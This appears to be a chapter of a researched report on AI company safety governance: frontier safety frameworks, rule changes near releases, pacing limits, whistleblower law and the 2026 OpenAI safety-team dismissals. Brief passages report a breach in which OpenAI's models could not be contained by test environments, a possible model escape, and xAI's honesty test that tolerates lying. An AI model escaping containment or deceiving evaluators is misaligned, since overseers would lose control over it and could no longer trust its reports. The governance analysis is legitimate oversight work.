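Who sits on the committee at Google matters a great deal, because product executives would hardly be a check on themselves. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework's governance section as thin and the external accountability as limited.

In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as more rigorous. Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model at the same time. Under the 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. That framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not have qualified for it.

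xAI's August 2025 framework proposed a "risk owner" for each kind of danger. It also accepted a model for release if the model lied in fewer than half the trials of an honesty test. xAI (2026) issued a new framework, effective from 30 June, and argues in it that nobody can fully anticipate how the public will use a model. That is true, but it is also a good reason to give somebody clear authority to withdraw one.

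### Models that have not been released

The Hugging Face breach happened before any launch gate applied. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, even one it did not plan to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now also monitors every internal use in which a model operates tools, because the breach showed that isolated test environments alone could not contain its strongest models.

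*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of monitoring on this scale at about 20%. Managers could be tempted to cut this monitoring in a busy month, so it will be a fair test of whether safety work survives when a schedule slips.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning may continue. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good results. The requirement would add a gate mid-training, when engineers can still change the model. OpenAI was still writing the detailed rules and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

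If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when the company reaches that judgement, so outsiders may not learn about the danger until the model has been in use for weeks. Staff should know sooner, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

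### Where to put the people who can object

Safety specialists inside a product team hear about plans early but answer to its manager, while those in a central group are more independent but often learn of them late. A company can get both advantages by seating specialists with the product team and having them report to a separate head of safety.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If so, these leaders still report outside the product line, which matters more than whether they belong to a single team.

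A launch committee brings legal, security and safety staff together to decide whether to release a product. Members can compare evidence, and nobody has to refuse the chief executive alone. However, each member may assume that another has checked the worst risks. A committee that can only advise, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, also depends on someone else to act on its advice.

A board can dismiss a chief executive, so its objections carry more weight. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Altman left it in 2024. But the members of any such committee work part-time and depend on management for most of their information. NASA's launch director could have stopped the Challenger launch, but nobody told him about the argument over the O-rings.

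Banks also have an internal audit team, which reports to the board and checks whether other staff followed the rules. Auditors seldom stop a particular launch, because they mostly review many past launches together. But they could compare planned and actual testing time over a year and report the result to the board. Anthropic's policy includes an internal review and a roughly annual outside review. The outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

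Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors over time, so that people who own no shares could restrain shareholders. Choosing directors is a strong power, but it works slowly and is little use just before a launch. In April 2026, Anthropic also let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

The Trust's power to approve or reject a report has two weaknesses. It applies only when comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has already approved the report, interprets the policy. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent.

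An ordinary engineer cannot halt a release under any of these designs. The designs differ in who hears the engineer's objection. An engineer whose team has its own specialists can ask one of them to take up the problem, but both may answer to the same product manager. With a central group, the engineer can go to someone outside that manager's control. Engineers can give their views to a launch committee or a board committee if it asks, and can speak to auditors without going through their manager.

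Anthropic's policy is unusually specific about how staff can report a breach. They can do so anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer. The board gets an update on reports every quarter, and the company promises to protect people from retaliation. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, and the board and the Trust receive the internal comments on it.

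An Anthropic engineer in a position like Boisjoly's could object in writing and expect the board to see the objection, but only after the chief executive had decided. The reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks a launch is dangerous even though it follows the rules has to rely on persuasion, or on comments on a report that comes out every few months.

### When rivals are less careful

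These arrangements have to work while other companies are racing. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes a clause that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the least careful company would still set the level that OpenAI has to exceed.

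Anthropic made a larger change to its policy. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. In the race models, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common limit would, which supports part of this argument.

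Judging each company only by the risk it adds is dangerous. Suppose one unprotected model on the market creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a second raises it to 11%, because criminals need only one. If two companies each expect the other to release such a model, each can truthfully say that its own adds only one percentage point, even though together they raise the chance from zero to 11%.

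Anthropic has tried to guard against this. When it uses such an argument, it must acknowledge that the total risk is high, compare its safeguards with competitors', report what it has done to warn the public, and get approval from the board and the Trust. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't reduce the temptation to use it.

The policy also contains three promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards or wait. If one rival finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

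Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that worries critics most. It says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case, so its policy is firmest where holding back would hurt the company least.

### Rules that change as models approach them

Anthropic revised its policy twice in 2025 and issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the Trust new powers over outside reviews, while others loosened it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one, because it thought the commitment added unnecessary complexity. In July 2026, it stopped promising to show the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees. The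 company was growing, and some of the material was highly sensitive.

Some rule changes came awkwardly close to a release. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its third safety level to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model that needed that level of protection. Anthropic said it made the change because the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a trick that defeated the model's safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee.

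In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, under which a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one sign of danger. Under the new wording, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while overall progress held steady or slowed. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Evidence of roughly this kind is less decisive under the new wording.

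OpenAI's August rewrite came as Astra approached the critical level for hacking. In 2025, the company had also stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks in its framework, a year after it rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness a medium risk. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and other policies.

Each change may have been right. A company learns most about a rule when it is about to apply it, and a bad rule can waste effort. Anthropic found that testing every three months made teams prioritise frequent tests over better ones, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. But a company has most to gain from loosening a rule just before that rule would delay a product. It could remove much of the suspicion about its motives by applying looser rules only after the next major model, and stricter ones immediately.

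### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known comparison of these companies. Outside experts grade each company in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic came first overall and in five areas, partly because of its transparency and governance. OpenAI led in risk assessment, where the reviewers credited its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades.

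The index makes it harder for a company to claim that its rules are as good as everyone else's, and xAI's result shows that publishing a framework is not enough for a good grade. But experts reading documents cannot see whether a reviewer dares to refuse the chief executive. Companies that disclose more are also easier to credit, and a company can keep first place while the whole field becomes less safe. Anthropic held first place five months after giving up its unconditional promise to pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute criticised the company in November for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Both judgements can be right, because a company that is safer than its competitors may still be taking unacceptable risks.

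### Slowing down together

By late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing to reduce the competitive pressure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and that each company not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

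Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a common limit would set a minimum that no company could go below without adequate safeguards.

Pachocki admits that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The race models described earlier differ on whether such openness helps companies hold back or tempts a leading company to take more risks.

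In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in using perplexity. It does not reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, which includes much of its skill at programming and science. Companies could also manipulate the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

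Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the leading edge, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the largest companies, the limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same would hold, particularly if companies put all their effort into the methods the limit still allowed.

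In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to require measures including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

He also announced what Anthropic would do without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, although that number means little without knowing how serious they were. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for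 AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost too inadequate for words. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the longer period. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.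 The wait is a real restriction, but it is much shorter than Amodei recommended, which indicates how far one company is willing to go alone.

Someone would also need to check that companies were keeping to a shared limit. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to admit them, and agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. If its rivals did the same, each company could slow down with less fear that the others were secretly racing ahead.

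## Taking a concern outside the team: reporting channels, protection and law

An engineer whose team rejects a safety concern can still take it to a compliance office, the board, a regulator or a journalist. A whistleblower is an employee who reports wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel. Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks involve no illegal act. If a company cuts its testing of a model's weapons knowledge from four weeks to one, for example, an employee who reports it may have no protection.

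In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider an OpenAI employee who, before the Hugging Face breach, had warned a government body that a model might escape from its test environment. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. Federal law has for decades protected people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. In the private sector, federal protection mostly depends on the type of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects staff at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It would help an engineer whose employer had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one whose employer had openly decided to do fewer of them.

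### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Much of their pay came as equity, and company documents let OpenAI cancel even the vested equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. Even a one-in-twenty chance of losing that much is an expected cost of about $100,000, and warning the public brings in no money to offset it.

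The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. Even though the company never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat of it could keep people quiet.

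In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which is reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let them go public if those channels failed.

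Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused their employers of recklessness but gave few details. The criticism is fair because readers could not judge dangers that nobody described. The lack of detail also illustrates the signatories' complaint, because their agreements forbade them to disclose more.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to give such protection to staff at the largest AI developers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few have done. These companies may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's own rules.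 The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report that the company skipped a test the framework requires without having to show a catastrophic risk.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month they must tell the person who reported a problem what the investigation has done, and each quarter they must pass reports to officers and directors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each breach of the transparency rules. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation has to sue, but only needs to show that the report contributed to a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would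 have dismissed the employee anyway.

The law's biggest weakness is that it defines a covered employee as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a product engineer who overhears that the tester had three days to test instead of three weeks probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. The law also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

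New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature dropped an earlier draft's protections for employees, so staff in New York rely on the state's general labour law. That law is better than SB 53 in one respect, because it protects employees in any industry, including former employees and independent contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally try to tell their employer first.

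The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities, or to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the largest models, opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, before the directive covered AI Act breaches. The directive applies only to reports of suspected breaches of EU rules, but careless testing can be a breach because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

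The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private AI companies and bar employment contracts that require private arbitration. An employee who won could get their job back with double back pay. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page lists the bill as still in committee. In June 2026, two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. That was a sensible route, given that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

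State protections could shrink if federal law overrode them (pre-emption). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. California was the most exposed because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But the president cannot repeal a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that by late November the main federal attempts had been an order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

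Congress may follow with a statute. In June, two members of the House drafted a plan to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list doesn't include whistleblower protection, and the bill spares laws that apply to everyone, so New York's labour law looks safe. Part of SB 53 looks less secure because it protects people who report breaches of transparency rules that the bill might displace. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive.

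### An engineer at a start-up

Suppose an engineer works for a 30-person start-up that uses another company's model to build and sell a tool for ranking job applicants. The release is late, and the manager skips the test for bias against women. The engineer objects, is overruled, and wants to tell someone outside the team.

| | Does it protect the engineer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | The start-up has not trained a frontier model, and biased hiring is not a catastrophic risk |
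| California's general whistleblower law | Perhaps | The engineer must reasonably believe that someone broke a law |
| New York's labour law | Perhaps | The same applies, since bias is hard to present as a danger to public health or safety |
| EU whistleblower directive | Perhaps | The skipped test must be one that EU rules require |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | It is still a bill |

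The engineer's legal position depends on whether the skipped test can be connected to a legal duty. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias each year, so a customer there might be breaking the law without knowing it. The start-up may also have told customers that it tests every version, which would make its advertising false. If neither is true, the engineer has seen a team take an unwise risk, but it may not legally count as wrongdoing.

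California's general law protects reports to a manager as well as to the state, so it would help to put the objection in writing and name the law or promise at stake. The engineer could also warn the model's supplier, which might cut off a customer that breaks its terms of use. However, these American laws do not protect reports to a private supplier.

### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff several places to report a problem, including an anonymous hotline, and confirms their right to go to the government. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and it released the people who had signed them from that restriction. In its scaling policy, Anthropic now promises that no such clause will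 stop anyone from publicly raising a safety concern. This is broader than SB 53, which does not protect public disclosures, although a company's promise is harder to enforce than a statute.

Google and Meta rely mainly on company-wide codes of conduct, which ban retaliation and offer a helpline for all kinds of misconduct. Someone worried about a model's hacking ability would use the same channel as someone reporting a false expense claim, and the person who answers may not know how to handle the report. xAI's 2025 framework said employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This leaves out serious dangers that are not imminent, which an engineer could still do something about.

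None of these policies requires anyone to change a product, so a concern can reach someone and still have no effect. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases could stay on schedule.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

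OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. In a later statement, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations.

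The researchers replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a news site, and denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company told her it fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

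Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reasons to guard its security weaknesses and its executives' email, and it could hardly admit outside evaluators if staff ignored the limits on what they may share. But investigators need confidential information, and someone inside has to supply it. American law gives little guidance on what staff may share with them. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. METR is neither, and SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient. Korbak's protection therefore came mainly from OpenAI's permission, and the two sides may disagree about how far that permission went.

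A written agreement could settle much of this in advance by listing what staff may show an evaluator without asking, naming someone outside the product line who can approve anything else, and requiring a record of each decision. The dispute matters beyond these three people because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify restricting that access, and that colleagues will now be afraid to speak.

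OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, sent the board a memo warning that the company was vulnerable to espionage, and said human resources gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI later fired him, mainly for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, according to his account in *OpenAI #8*, an essay by Mowshowitz. He said the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

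In each case, the employer gave a reason that would justify dismissal if true, and the employee suspected a different one. A company may also have both motives. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof helps in such cases because employees rarely have access to the messages in which managers discussed the dismissal.

### Does protection work?

The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties as a result.

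Money made a large difference. People who expose fraud against the American government can receive a share of what it recovers. These rewards matter mainly in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the study and 14% of the others. The study found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous cases. It covers only frauds that came to light, and health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is wide. A reward would be harder to arrange for AI safety, because preventing a disaster doesn't recover any money to share.

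Legal protection alone has a weaker record. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of claims under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. Some of the claims were surely weak, but officials also rejected many on narrow legal grounds, such as whether the law covered that type of company or wrongdoing. Claims under SB 53 could be rejected in a similar way because of how it defines a covered employee.

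Financial security may help more people come forward. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their state raised unemployment benefits, presumably because losing a job would cost them less. This fits the accounts of software engineers who could refuse work because they had something to fall back on, though unemployment benefits would do little for workers whose visas depend on their jobs.

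Reports also seem to improve companies' behaviour. Wilde (2017) found that companies accused by a whistleblower were less likely than similar companies to misstate their accounts over the next two years. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports to internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Companies that receive many reports may also be better managed, which could explain part of this difference.

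### Acting together

A large group of employees is harder to dismiss than a few people. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The ban lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it.

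The strongest display of staff power at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many believed in his leadership, but they also had equity whose value depended on the company's survival. Employees who own a large stake can block almost any company decision, but they also have a financial reason to let a profitable launch go ahead.

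In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within days, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. If staff at rival companies all refuse the same work, they can reduce the pressure to race, but this letter was not binding.

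American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions. Its protection is less clear for protests about what a product does to other people, and the law excludes supervisors. In 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted work. Unions could negotiate a right to refuse dangerous work or a seat on a launch committee, but few AI engineers belong to a union.

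### Licensing engineers

Civil engineers who approve a bridge usually need a state licence, and they can lose it if they approve an unsafe design. Supporters of licensing want a similar system for software engineers. An engineer could then tell a manager "I can't sign this" without claiming to know better than the whole company, and the manager could not ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead.

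Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. The examiners discontinued it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required a licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one. The ACM had opposed licensing from the start, arguing that software engineering had no settled body of knowledge to examine and that a licence would give the public false confidence.

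That objection is stronger for AI, where researchers disagree about how to test a model for deception and an exam could be out of date within a year. Licensing every programmer would also burden people whose mistakes harm nobody, and when executives force a decision, the company could blame the engineer who signed off on it. A narrower version would license only the people who approve the riskiest releases. California has instead started with people outside the companies, passing laws in September 2026 that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues.
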